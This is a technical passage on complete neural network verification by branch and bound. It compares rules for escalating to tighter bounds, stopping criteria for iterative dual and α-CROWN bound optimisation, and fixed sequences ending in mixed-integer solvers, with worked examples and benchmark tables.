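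Now suppose the tighter bound takes three times as long as the looser one. The stratified rule escalates because 4.1 is above 3. If each looser bound takes one unit of time, the predicted total falls from 127 units to 31 × 3 = 93. The BaDNB rule keeps splitting because the gain from splitting, i = 0.1, is larger than Δ/r = 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067.

The two rules disagree because they count the cost of splitting differently. The quantity Δ/i is the number of levels of splitting that the tighter bound replaces, which here is two. In a large tree the "−1" in each size formula hardly matters, and the ratio of the sizes is close to 2^(Δ/i). The conditions for escalating are then:

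- stratified rule: 2^(Δ/i) > r
- BaDNB rule: Δ/i > r

The BaDNB rule counts two levels of splitting as two bound computations. That is right for a single path down the tree, but each level doubles the number of subproblems, so two extra levels make the whole tree about four times as large. The gap between the rules widens as the overhead ratio grows:

| Overhead ratio r | Stratified rule escalates when Δ/i is above | BaDNB rule escalates when Δ/i is above |
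|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 100 |

Because 2^x is always larger than x, the BaDNB rule is the more cautious of the two when both use the same measurements and the tree is large.

That caution can be correct on parallel hardware. The widest level of the 127-subproblem tree has 64 subproblems, and De Palma and colleagues used batches of 100 to 1,600, so each level fits in one batch. If a GPU takes the same time for a batch however full it is, the looser bound needs seven rounds, one per level. The tighter bound needs five rounds, each three times as long, which equals 15 rounds with the looser bound. Splitting is then about twice as fast, and the stratified rule is wrong to choose the tighter bound.

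This advantage disappears once there are many more open subproblems than fit in a batch, because the time then grows with their number again. On one of the benchmark networks, BaDNB visited an average of about 38,500 subproblems per query, so the tree-size count is more accurate for most of the work there. The count per level is more accurate early in a search or on an easy query.

### Where the size formula breaks down

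The large-tree approximation leaves out l, but the full stratified formula includes it. With i = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2 as before, the predicted sizes change as the bound approaches zero:

| Cheap bound l | Cheap size | Tight size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 127 | 31 | 4.1 |
| −0.4 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| −0.2 | 7 | 1 | 7.0 |
| −0.1 | 3 | 0 | undefined |
| −0.05 | 1.8 | −0.3 | −6.2 |

The table makes sense down to the row for l = −0.2. The ratio rises because the tighter bound gets close to closing the subproblem, which is when it is most useful. In the rows below that, the formula gives impossible tree sizes, since any tree has at least one subproblem. When the predicted tight bound, l + Δ, is between zero and i, the formula gives a size of less than one. The size is zero when the bound equals i and negative when the bound exceeds i.

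Both kinds of error can change the decision. Suppose l = −0.25, i = 0.1, Δ = 0.4 and r = 3. The tighter bound should reach 0.15 and close the subproblem without further splitting, in three units of time. The looser bound needs three more levels, or 15 subproblems in all. But the formula gives a tight size of −0.29 and a ratio of −35. Because this ratio is not above 3, a verifier that applied the rule literally would stay with the looser bound.

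The opposite error occurs at l = −0.11 with Δ = 0.2. The formula gives a size of 0.07 for the tighter bound's tree and a ratio of 46, so the verifier would escalate even at an overhead ratio of 40. But the tree for the looser bound has only seven subproblems and the tree for the tighter bound has one, so escalating is worse whenever the overhead ratio is above 7.

The published formula sets no minimum size, but replacing any size below 1 with 1 corrects the decision in both examples. In the first, the ratio becomes 10.3 and the verifier escalates. In the second, the ratio becomes 3.3 and the verifier keeps splitting at an overhead ratio of 40.

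The problem can arise on very small networks too. In the three-neuron example from the previous section with c = 1.5, the first split raised the optimised linear bound from −0.7 by an average of i = 0.3. The size formula then predicts 9.1 subproblems, which is fairly close to the actual seven. The joint constraint's bound of 0.3 is exactly i above zero, so the formula predicts a tree of size zero, but the proof takes one subproblem.

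### Uneven trees

In that small example, one child gained nothing from the first split and the other gained 0.6. The child that gained nothing then closed after one more split, which raised the bound by 1 in both of its children. The average gain along that path would have been near zero just before the most useful split in the tree, and under either rule, this would have been a reason to escalate.

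A complete tree requires equal gains on both sides of every split. Suppose instead that every split raises one child's bound by 0.05 and the other's by 0.15, which keeps the average at 0.1. The looser bound, which starts at −0.6, then needs 257 subproblems instead of 127, because the paths that gain only 0.05 at a time are much longer. The tighter bound, which starts at −0.4, needs 55 instead of 31. The complete-tree predictions are too low by about half, but the ratio between the two tree sizes rises only from 4.1 to 4.7. The stratified rule uses only the ratio, so uneven trees affect it less than the errors in its size estimates suggest.

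The method for choosing splits affects how uneven the tree gets. The stratified rule assumes a complete tree, but it ran inside BaBSR, an earlier verifier whose splitting method does little to produce one. BaBSR scores each candidate split by the larger of the two children's estimated improvements, so a split with a high score may improve only one child. BaDNB, whose rule ignores the shape of the tree, has a more balanced search because it scores splits by the smaller improvement, which De Palma and colleagues chose in order to balance the tree.

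The size formula also counts every subproblem in the subtree. This makes sense only if the property is true, because a counterexample would end the search early. All the properties in the stratified rule's main benchmark were true, so it doesn't show how the rule performs on false ones.

### Why escalation comes deep in the tree

A verifier usually splits first on the neurons with the highest estimated gain, which leaves less to gain from later splits. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* reports diminishing returns from additional splits in larger and less regularised networks. Both rules favour splitting while its gains are high, so the verifier tends to escalate to the tighter bound deep in the tree.

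Suppose the first split gains 0.3 and each later one gains 20% less than the one before. The first eight gains are then 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06. With Δ = 0.2 and r = 3, the stratified rule's large-tree condition requires a gain below 0.126, which first happens at the fifth split. BaDNB requires a gain below 0.067, which first happens at the eighth.

The moving average delays the switch further because it still includes the larger gains from higher up the tree. With a weight of a = 0.5, the average falls below the stratified threshold at the seventh split and below BaDNB's at the tenth. A complete tree is four times as wide two levels further down, so even a short delay can make the verifier compute many fast, loose bounds that close no branches. A higher weight would shorten the delay but make the average more sensitive to a single unusual split.

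The stratified rule's size estimates are also too low when gains fall. Suppose the first split of the earlier subproblem at −0.6 gains 0.1, with each further split gaining 10% less than the one before. The looser bound then needs nine levels instead of six, or 1,023 subproblems. The tighter bound needs five levels instead of four, or 63 subproblems. The true ratio is 16, but the formula assumes a constant Δ and gives 4.1, so it understates the benefit of escalating.

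However, Δ is unlikely to stay constant. Once the search fixes a neuron's phase, no relaxation of that neuron can be tighter than another. As the search fixes more neurons, a tighter relaxation can help on fewer of them, so Δ tends to shrink along with i. If both have halved after several levels of splitting, Δ/i is unchanged and there is no new reason to escalate. A rule that divides an old measurement of Δ by the current, smaller i would escalate anyway.

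In the worked example, suppose Δ was measured as 0.2 near the root but is actually 0.1 at the subproblem. The tight tree then has 63 subproblems instead of 31, and the ratio is 2.0. At an overhead ratio of 3, escalating takes 189 units of time and splitting takes 127. BaDNB tests at depth 4, which reduces this error compared with testing at the root, but a search can run far deeper. Repeating the test at greater depths would keep Δ current but would require computing a few extra tight bounds.

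The measurement of i is also biased because, in both papers, the solver starts each child from the multipliers it found for the parent. If the parent's bound had not converged, part of the child's gain comes from the extra iterations and would have appeared without a split. Splitting therefore looks more effective than it is, especially on the lowest settings, where the solver stops earliest.

### Errors in the overhead ratio

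BaDNB can estimate its overhead ratio fairly easily because its bounds differ only in the number of iterations. Twice the iterations take about twice as long, so BaDNB moves up to the tighter bound when Δ is more than twice i. The stratified rule compares two relaxations, and each iteration on the tighter one also takes longer. The paper uses only a rough estimate of the ratio for this rule.

This weakness has a limited effect. If the true overhead ratio is 6 instead of 3, the value of Δ/i that justifies escalation rises from 1.6 to 2.6 under the stratified rule's large-tree condition, compared with a rise from 3 to 6 under the BaDNB rule.

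However, the stratified rule is more sensitive to errors in Δ and i because they appear in an exponent. If Δ is 0.15 instead of 0.2 in the worked example, the predicted tight tree grows from 31 to 44 subproblems and the ratio falls to 2.9. This 25% error in Δ is enough to reverse the decision when the overhead ratio is 3.

Splits also take different amounts of time. If a verifier recomputes neuron ranges after every split, a split in an early layer requires more work because it affects all the layers after it. De Palma and colleagues saw this on their deepest network, where one way of scoring splits led to fewer subproblems but longer running times because it favoured early layers. BaDNB avoids the problem by computing the ranges only at the root. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* instead adjusts each candidate split's expected gain for the computation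 it would require. BaDNB similarly compares gains per unit of time, but it does so to choose between splitting and tightening.

### The fixed thresholds that came first

The stratified rule replaced a simpler scheme by the same group. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, switched a subproblem and all its descendants to the tighter bound when it passed four tests:

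- The whole query looked hard, meaning that the search had at least 200 open subproblems.
- The subproblem's lower bound was within 0.5 of zero, so that a tighter bound had a reasonable chance of closing it.
- The subproblem was deep enough in the tree. The minimum depth was set to 0, so this test had no effect in the experiments.
- The moving average of the gain from splitting was below 0.1.

The paper prints the second test as "lower bound ≤ 0.5", which every open subproblem would pass, but the accompanying explanation shows that the 0.5 limit applies to the bound's distance from zero. Of the tests applied to individual subproblems, the one on the gain from splitting affected performance most.

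De Palma and colleagues described the trade-off behind these numbers. Escalating too soon wastes time on queries that loose bounds would have settled. Waiting too long lets the tree grow, and the verifier then has to compute the slow bound on many subproblems.

In the worked example, the subproblem fails two of the tests because its bound is 0.6 from zero and its average gain of 0.1 is not below the threshold. If the bound were −0.45 and the gain 0.09, the verifier would escalate on any query with enough open subproblems. Neither Δ nor r appears in the tests, so it would escalate whether the tighter bound added 0.2 or 0.002, and whether it took 3 or 300 times as long.

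The thresholds also depend on the scale of the network's output. Multiplying the final layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every margin, bound and gain by ten but does not change whether the property holds. The gain of 0.09 becomes 0.9, and the verifier no longer escalates. The newer rules avoid this because they use only ratios such as Δ/i and l/i, which the scaling does not change.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* calls its replacement "adaptive and more intuitive" than the thresholds. The main benefit is that users no longer have to choose thresholds for each network. The new rule made little difference to speed in the main experiments, where both papers tested the same pair of GPU bounds on the same three networks. Average running times changed by between −9% and +3%, and the number of subproblems fell by 8%, 12% and 35%.

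The old scheme had one practical advantage on easy queries, which is that it computed no tight bounds until 200 subproblems were open. The stratified rule computes one at the root of every query to estimate Δ, and this can take a noticeable part of the total time when a query needs only a few fast bounds.

### Choosing the moment to switch

Even if every assumption behind the stratified rule holds, switching as soon as its condition does is not always the fastest option. In the worked example, the tighter bound closes nothing until depth 4, where the cheap bound has reached −0.2 and adding Δ brings it to zero. Tight bounds on the 15 subproblems above that level leave all of them open. A verifier could instead use the cheap bound on those 15 and the tight bound only on the 16 subproblems at depth 4:

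| Schedule | Bound computations | Time, in cheap-bound units |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap bound throughout | 127 cheap | 127 |
| Tight bound from the start | 31 tight | 93 |
| Tight bound from depth 4 | 15 cheap, 16 tight | 63 |

Waiting saves about a third of the time compared with escalating immediately, but only if the verifier escalates at the right level. If it waits one level longer, it computes 31 cheap bounds and then 32 tight ones, which takes 127 units and removes the saving.

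This somewhat supports the old scheme's test of distance from zero, although its fixed limit of 0.5 would be too large here. A limit equal to Δ would fit the example exactly. The BaDNB rule has no such test, since l does not appear in its condition. It also takes i from the subproblem with the lowest bound in the batch, the one a tighter bound is least likely to close.

This calculation is only approximate for real searches. The tighter bound improves more on some subproblems than on others, so it may close a few of them earlier than expected from Δ. When it leaves a subproblem open, it still has some use, because the subproblem's children start from the improved multipliers. Both effects favour switching somewhat earlier than in the example.

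One way to allow for such variation is to treat the result of extra work as uncertain. *Branch-And-Bound Models and Strong Branching* (2023) does this for a related decision in integer programming. Strong branching tests a candidate split by solving the linear programs of both children before committing to it, and the solver has to decide whether to test one more candidate. The expected number of linear programs if it does is

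2 + p × T₀ + (1 − p) × T₁.

The 2 is the number of linear programs for the test, and p is the probability that the new candidate is worse than the best one so far. T₀ is the tree size with the current best candidate, and T₁ is the expected tree size if the new one is better. Another test is worthwhile if this total is below T₀.

The same reasoning can apply to a single tight bound. Suppose a subproblem's cheap bound has failed and its cheap tree would have N subproblems in total, so N − 1 remain. If a tight bound has probability q of closing the subproblem, trying it once saves q × (N − 1) cheap bounds on average and takes as long as r of them. The attempt is worthwhile if

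q × (N − 1) > r.

With r = 3, a 2.4% chance of success is enough to justify trying the tighter bound if the tree has 127 subproblems, but the chance has to be above 50% if the tree has seven. If the attempt fails, the verifier can still return to the looser bound for the children. The BaDNB and stratified rules have no equivalent of q and treat Δ as a fixed amount that the tighter bound always adds.

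## Stopping a bound optimisation before it converges

Iterative methods such as α-CROWN and BaDNB's dual solver produce a new lower bound at every iteration, so a verifier also has to decide how long to run them on each subproblem. If the bound passes zero at iteration 5 of 50, the other 45 are unnecessary. If it can't pass zero, it may be better to stop and split the subproblem.

### Why every iterate is a valid bound

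Stopping early is safe because of weak duality, a general property of constrained minimisation. Suppose the task is to minimise f(v) over every v that satisfies a condition h(v) = 0. For any multiplier ρ, define

q(ρ) = min of f(v) + ρ × h(v),

where the minimum now ignores the condition. For any v that does satisfy it, the added term is zero and the expression equals f(v). The new minimum therefore covers every value the original problem allows, and perhaps some lower ones, so q(ρ) is never above the true minimum. An optimiser looks for the ρ that makes q(ρ) highest, but the bound is valid whether or not it finds it.

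De Palma and colleagues apply this to the triangle relaxation by giving each ReLU's input two copies. The linear layer before the ReLU determines one copy, z_A, and the triangle limits the other, z_B. The condition h is that the two copies are equal. Without this condition, the problem separates into small, easy pieces. For an unstable neuron, the solver evaluates the triangle's three corners and keeps the lowest value. The difference z_B − z_A then gives the direction in which to change the multiplier.

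The three-neuron example, f = c − y₁ − y₂ + y₃, has one multiplier per neuron. With multipliers (½, ½, 0), the lowest corner values are −1, −1 and 0. The remaining piece is −x₁, which has a minimum of −1, so the bound is c − 3. Other multipliers give other bounds:

| Multipliers (ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃) | Lower bound on f | Equal to |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | c − 4 | Interval bound |
| (¼, ¼, 0) | c − 3.5 | |
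| (½, ½, 0) | c − 3 | One-pass linear bound |
| (½, ½, −1) | c − 2.2 | Triangle program's optimum |
| (1, 1, 0) | c − 6 | |

All five are valid lower bounds, even the last, which is worse than the interval bound because the step was too long. If c is 3.2, the verifier can stop at the third row.

The same holds for the slopes and multipliers of optimised linear bounds. Wang and colleagues point out that any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so β-CROWN is sound even if it is stopped before it converges.

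Completeness is harder to guarantee when the optimisation stops early. When a subproblem's splits contradict each other, no input satisfies them, and β-CROWN detects this because the bound rises without limit. If the optimisation stops before the bound passes zero, the empty subproblem stays open and the search splits it again unnecessarily. The completeness proof therefore needs the optimisation to converge in subproblems where the search has split every unstable neuron. The optimisation is concave there, and Wang and colleagues note that a line search, which adjusts the length of each step, can guarantee convergence. They add that most runs finish or time out before the search reaches such subproblems.

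### How much tightness an early stop costs

Wang and colleagues' results include a useful test of stopping early, on seven image classifiers with 200 images each. They ran α-CROWN, with 20 iterations as their standard setting, and separately solved the triangle program using the neuron ranges that α-CROWN had found. The linear-programming solver proved no additional images on any network and took about 15 to 360 times as long. Its bounds may still have been tighter, but not by enough to change the sign of any of them. The test did not involve splitting.

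Other methods need far more time before their bounds are useful. SDP-FO solves a semidefinite relaxation, which uses matrix constraints and can be tighter than the triangle relaxation. It typically takes two to three hours to converge, and Wang and colleagues found that its bounds were very loose during the first three minutes. β-CROWN with branch and bound raised its bounds considerably in that time.

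### Three reasons to stop

A verifier may end a run for any of these reasons:

- The bound has passed zero, so the subproblem is closed.
- Progress has stalled, and further iterations no longer raise the bound.
- Zero looks out of reach, and splitting is a better use of the time even though the bound is still rising.

The following invented trace has three subproblems, A, B and C, in one batch. A's distance from its final bound of 0.30 shrinks by 20% per iteration, and C's distance from −1.40 shrinks by 10%. B reaches its best bound at iteration 10 and then moves back and forth just below it. The table gives the best bound so far:

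| Iteration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.30 | −3.00 |
| 1 | −0.34 | −0.20 | −2.84 |
| 2 | −0.21 | −0.13 | −2.70 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −2.57 |
| 5 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −2.34 |
| 10 | 0.21 | −0.04 | −1.96 |
| 20 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −1.59 |
| 50 | 0.30 | −0.04 | −1.41 |

A passes zero at iteration 5 and can stop there. B never passes zero, so if the verifier is set to stop after ten iterations without improvement, B stops at iteration 20.

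Neither test stops C, whose bound is still rising slightly at iteration 50. But its first three gains are 0.160, 0.144 and 0.130, each 90% of the one before. If that pattern continues, the remaining gains add up to

0.130 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.17,

which would take the bound from −2.57 to about −1.40. A verifier that makes this calculation can stop C at iteration 3 and split it.

### Predicting where the bound will end

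A forecast from so few iterations is unreliable because it is sensitive to the measured ratio between successive gains. For B at iteration 3, a ratio of 0.6 gives a predicted final bound of −0.04, but a ratio of 0.75 would give 0.02, and the verifier would continue. For C, changing the ratio from 0.9 to 0.95 would move the prediction from −1.40 to −0.10. Real gains are also less regular than those in these examples. The documented options for auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that α,β-CROWN uses, do not include such a forecast. BaDNB's rule for raising iteration counts compares average gains instead of predicting a particular bound's final value.

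The verifier can also use weak duality to prove that the bound cannot reach zero. No dual bound exceeds the margin at any point the relaxation allows. In the three-neuron example, the triangle relaxation allows x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, y₁ = y₂ = 1.5 and y₃ = 0.8, where the margin is c − 2.2. If c is 2, no multipliers can raise the bound above −0.2. The verifier can therefore split immediately, and the search then finishes in five subproblems.

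Such a point is hard to find. The dual solver's minimisers usually don't qualify, because the two copies of a neuron's input have different values until the solver converges. The test also fails if the method tightens neuron ranges during the run, as β-CROWN can, because the relaxation then changes.

Even when the bound on C cannot reach zero, a few more iterations can be worthwhile. In De Palma and colleagues' search, each child starts from its parent's multipliers, so progress on the parent can carry over. An iteration on C runs once, but after a split the verifier has to run one on each child. Starting from inherited multipliers also requires smaller steps. For their supergradient solver, which follows the disagreement between the copies, they used an initial step size of 0.01 for stand-alone bounds and 0.001 inside the search.

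### Stopping controls in auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN

auto_LiRPA handles the sign test through an option called `stop_criterion_func`. This is a function that returns true or false for each element of a batch, where an element is typically one subproblem. By default it always returns false, so the library does not stop at zero unless the calling program supplies a criterion.

The library has built-in stopping criteria based on the minimum, maximum, mean or sum of an element's bounds, which differ when a query has several margins. If every margin must be positive, as in the usual robustness query, the lowest bound must pass the threshold. Li and colleagues describe queries in which at least one of several conditions must hold, and for these a single positive bound is enough. A positive mean or sum proves less, because one large bound can outweigh a negative one.

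A verifier that stops at the first positive bound often gets one barely above zero, where rounding errors matter most. Setting the stopping threshold slightly above zero leaves some room for these errors but takes a few more iterations.

The `early_stop_patience` option stops the optimisation when progress stalls, by default after 10 iterations without improvement. If the whole batch shares one count, a subproblem like C can keep the others running because its bound still improves a little at each iteration.

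The `keep_best` option, which is on by default, makes the library save and return the slopes, multipliers and bounds from the best iteration. If it is off, the library returns the result from the last iteration, even if a long step has just made the bound worse.

The other option, `start_save_best`, sets how far into the run this saving begins. With the default of 0.5, a run of 100 iterations starts saving after iteration 50. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, explains that skipping the early iterations makes the run more efficient. Skipping them suits a long run whose best bounds come late. But a run that stops at iteration 5 because its bound has passed zero ends before saving begins, so the software has to handle early stops separately.

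### Removing solved subproblems from a batch

A stopping test saves less computation if stopped subproblems stay in the batch. Suppose the verifier stops subproblem A at iteration 5, B at iteration 20 and C at iteration 3. If each leaves the batch when it stops, the total is 28 subproblem-iterations. If all three stay until the last one stops, the total is 60. Running all three for a fixed 50 iterations takes 150 and still closes only A.

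These totals overstate the time saved on a GPU, which can bound three subproblems about as fast as one. Removing solved subproblems starts to save noticeable time when the batch is large enough to keep the GPU fully occupied. Removal also takes time, because the program has to copy the remaining slopes, multipliers and ranges into a smaller batch. It therefore makes sense to wait until a fair share of the batch is solved before rebuilding it.

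The β-CROWN algorithm (Wang et al., 2021) removes solved subproblems only between rounds. It optimises the whole batch, filters out the subproblems with positive bounds, and returns the rest to the list for splitting.

A robustness query on a ten-class network has nine margins, one for each rival label, and one-pass CROWN bounds may already prove some of them. MathWorks documents an option, `SolverPruneAfterCrown`, that drops those labels before α-CROWN starts. If CROWN proves seven of the nine margins, α-CROWN optimises only two. The option is off by default.

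### How many iterations verifiers allow

MathWorks sets default limits of 100 iterations for α-CROWN before branching and 50 for optimising the slopes and multipliers during branch and bound. In 2021, Wang and colleagues used 20 iterations. The lower limit during branching makes sense because the verifier runs α-CROWN on the original query once but may have to bound many thousands of subproblems.

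MathWorks notes that these defaults depend on the algorithm the user selects, and benchmark configurations often replace them. An α,β-CROWN configuration for ACAS Xu, which MathWorks translates into MATLAB settings, allows only 10 iterations in both phases. It also starts the search with one-pass bounds and switches to α-CROWN after 20 seconds, so the 10 iterations apply only to queries that last that long.

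The step size matters as much as the number of iterations. By default, each iteration shortens the step by 2%, which leaves about 13% of the initial length after 100 iterations. A bound curve therefore levels off partly because the steps get shorter, so a flat curve does not show that the bound is near its optimum. For longer runs, MathWorks suggests a slower decay, such as 1% per iteration, which leaves 37% after 100 iterations.

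The initial step size for the slopes is 0.01 during branch and bound, compared with 0.1 before branching. auto_LiRPA's default optimiser, Adam, typically moves a variable by no more than about the step size at each iteration. Over 50 iterations with the default decay, a slope can therefore move only about 0.3 within its range of 0 to 1. These settings suit slopes that start near good values. From a poor start, the run could reach its iteration limit, or appear to stall, while the bound can still improve.

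Iteration counts are also hard to compare between solvers. De Palma and colleagues tested three dual solvers inside the same branch-and-bound search and set them to run 100, 160 and 260 iterations so that each took roughly the same time.

### Why a fixed count fails for a mixed batch

A fixed limit near the bend in the root's bound curve, where the gains level off, works reasonably well if later subproblems behave like the root. However, De Palma and colleagues point out that subproblems in the same batch can need very different levels of tightness. In the trace above, A reaches 90% of its total gain by iteration 11, B by iteration 5 and C by iteration 22. Yet A needs only 5 iterations to close, and no number of iterations can close B or C. The useful stopping point therefore depends on where the curve is relative to zero, as well as on the shape that determines the bend.

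A fixed iteration limit can be slightly too low or far too high for the same batch. With a limit of 4, A's bound stops at −0.03 and the verifier splits A, although one more iteration would have closed it. With a limit of 22, chosen to suit C, A and B run much longer than necessary and C still has to be split.

The root can also be a poor guide to the rest of the search. Its optimisation starts from a one-pass bound, while a child's can start from multipliers already optimised for its parent, so the child's bound may level off much sooner. An iteration limit based on the root would then be too high for the child, even if every subproblem in the batch were equally difficult.

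### Time limits on linear programming solvers

A linear-programming solver can also stop before it finishes, but the result is less useful. In De Palma and colleagues' comparison of bounds, stopping Gurobi early loosened the bounds and saved almost no time. They set Gurobi's time limit to the time their proximal solver, one of the three dual solvers, took to run 400 iterations. Gurobi used the dual simplex method, which moves between candidate solutions of the dual problem, and it could stop only at the end of an iteration, and its iterations were slow.

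A dual iteration on a GPU uses operations similar to those in a forward or backward pass through the network, so a verifier can stop at almost any time. The dual solvers also started from CROWN's multipliers, so they would have returned CROWN's bound even after zero iterations.

The same group then compared one-pass bounds, 100 iterations of the proximal solver and exact Gurobi solutions inside BaBSR. The table gives the average time per property and the share of properties that timed out after an hour, on three image classifiers:

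| Bound used in the search | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| Proximal, 100 iterations | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| Gurobi, exact | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |

Stopping the proximal solver after 100 iterations was faster than solving the linear program exactly with Gurobi, even though the search visited far more subproblems. On the Base network, the search averaged about 166,000 subproblems with the proximal solver and 7,000 with Gurobi. The one-pass bounds were the slowest on all three networks, despite running on the same kind of GPU as the proximal solver. They were too loose to close enough subproblems, and they could not reuse multipliers from the parent. Gurobi ran on six processor cores, so the table doesn't show how much of the proximal solver's advantage over it came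 from stopping early and how much came from the GPU.

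## Fixed sequences, time triggers and exact solvers as the last step

A simpler way to escalate is to fix the order of the methods in advance. The verifier runs the fastest method first, passes whatever it leaves undecided to the next, and runs the slowest last. The last method may be an exact solver, which reaches a definite answer given enough time. Researchers used such schedules before the adaptive rules existed, at first to decide how much work to spend on the range of a single neuron.

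### Integer programs for ReLU networks

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write verification as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the output y must satisfy

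y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

When a = 0, the third condition forces y down to 0, and when a = 1, the fourth forces it down to z. If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the same conditions describe the triangle relaxation. In the three-neuron example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give z₁ = 1, and the relaxation allows y₁ = 1.5 with a = ¾. If a must be a whole number, it has to be 1 here, so y₁ must equal its true value, 1.

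A solver such as Gurobi handles these variables with its own branch and bound, solving a linear program at each node. A neuron with a known sign needs no such variable, so tightening the ranges beforehand can make the final program much smaller.

### Tightening a range only while its sign is unknown

Tjeng and colleagues call their schedule progressive bounds tightening. The verifier first computes a neuron's range with interval arithmetic. If the range does not cross zero, the verifier stops tightening it, because the neuron's ReLU is then linear and a narrower range would not improve the final program. Otherwise, it recomputes the range with a linear program that covers the earlier layers and replaces their ReLUs with triangle relaxations. An integer program over the same layers would give the exact range.

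Suppose the example network had a second layer, in which each neuron receives y₁ + y₂ minus a constant. The lower end of each range is negative, so the sign depends on the upper end:

| Neuron's input | Upper end, intervals | Upper end, linear program | Upper end, integer program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ + y₂ − 4.5 | −0.5 | not needed | not needed | Always off |
| y₁ + y₂ − 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | not needed | Always off |
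| y₁ + y₂ − 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Always off |
| y₁ + y₂ − 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Unstable |

The neuron in the last row goes through every method and still needs an integer variable, but the methods narrow its range, which makes its triangle relaxation smaller.

The paper's experiments use only intervals and linear programs. Tjeng and colleagues describe the integer program as a further option, but its solving time can grow exponentially in deeper layers. They note that a verifier can stop solving early and still use the best bound proved so far.

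To measure how much time the schedule saves, they removed it and ran linear programs without trying intervals first. The test used a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1. The average time per image rose from 3.52 to 7.77 seconds. The final solver explored an average of 1.91 nodes in both versions, which suggests that its program was equally tight. The schedule alone therefore made verification about 2.2 times as fast.

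Nearly all of the saving came from finding ranges, which took 3.44 seconds with the schedule and 7.66 without it. Intervals take almost no time, so about 45% of the linear-programming work remained (p ≈ 0.45 in the earlier formula, c = c_cheap + p × c_tight), assuming that the linear programs take similar times and other overheads are small.

A good order of methods helped the same verifier, but much less than using the available information in the ranges. Finding the ranges over all possible images, instead of only those near the image in question, raised the average time to 58 seconds. Replacing each range's separate lower and upper limits with a single symmetric limit, as some earlier verifiers did, raised it to 4,598 seconds.

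*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) compares several ways of tightening ranges before solving an integer program for neural controllers. The choice of method is especially important for controllers because a query can span several time steps, and the ranges have to carry through all of them.

### How far an exact last step can help

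The MNIST network in that test was well suited to an exact solver. It was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case error, and on average only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. For more than 95% of the images, the final solver did not branch. A second network with the same architecture was trained on adversarial examples instead. It averaged 546 unstable ReLUs, 4.5 times as many, and took 136 seconds per image, 39 times as long.

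Even a small network can be too hard for an exact solver. On a network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, about 298 of them unstable, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images. An earlier verifier based on a semidefinite relaxation had already proved 372 of those images robust. An exact solver with a time limit can therefore prove less than a good relaxation.

The choice of solver also affects speed. On the easier network, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier averaged 3.5 seconds with the commercial solver Gurobi, compared with 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 with GLPK, which are both open-source. With GLPK, almost 4% of the images timed out.

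### Sending selected neurons to slower solvers

Tjeng and colleagues treat every neuron of unknown sign the same way. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents RefineZono, a verifier that uses slower solvers only where they seem most useful and fast enough to be practical.

It starts with zonotopes, which write each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables that neurons share, each ranging from −1 to 1. Sharing the variables preserves some of the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. For an unstable ReLU, a zonotope adds a new variable and encloses the function in a parallelogram. In the three-neuron example, this gives f ≥ c − 2.68, the same as a one-pass linear bound whose lower lines have the same slope as the upper ones.

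RefineZono then narrows the ranges layer by layer. In the early layers it uses integer programs, which stay small because they cover only the part of the network up to the neuron being bounded. On the fully connected MNIST networks, for example, it uses them for layers 2 to 4. It switches to linear programs in later layers and can use zonotopes alone for the last ones.

Within a layer, RefineZono skips neurons that are certainly off. It can rank the rest by the width of their range and by the total size of their outgoing weights, then add the two ranks. The top-ranked neurons get a fixed time limit per solve, one second on those MNIST networks. The next group gets half the average time the solver needed for the first group.

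Singh and colleagues used RefineZono as a complete verifier that ran zonotopes first and an integer program only if they failed. It took an average of 28 seconds per image on a small MNIST network called 3×50. The same kind of integer program took 123 seconds with ranges from intervals and 35 seconds with ranges from linear programs. All three versions proved 85% of the images robust. An intermediate bound was therefore useful, although it saved only a fifth of the time compared with linear programs.

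On a hard ACAS Xu property, the researchers divided the input region into 6,300 parts and ran RefineZono on each. The proof took 227 seconds, more than four times faster than the fastest earlier verifier they compared it with. Dividing the region also contributed to this speedup, so the ratio does not measure the effect of the sequence alone.

For larger networks, where a complete proof took too long, Singh and colleagues compared RefineZono with two single-stage methods. DeepZ uses zonotopes, and DeepPoly is as precise as CROWN. The table gives the share of images each method proved robust and its average time per image:

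| Network | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
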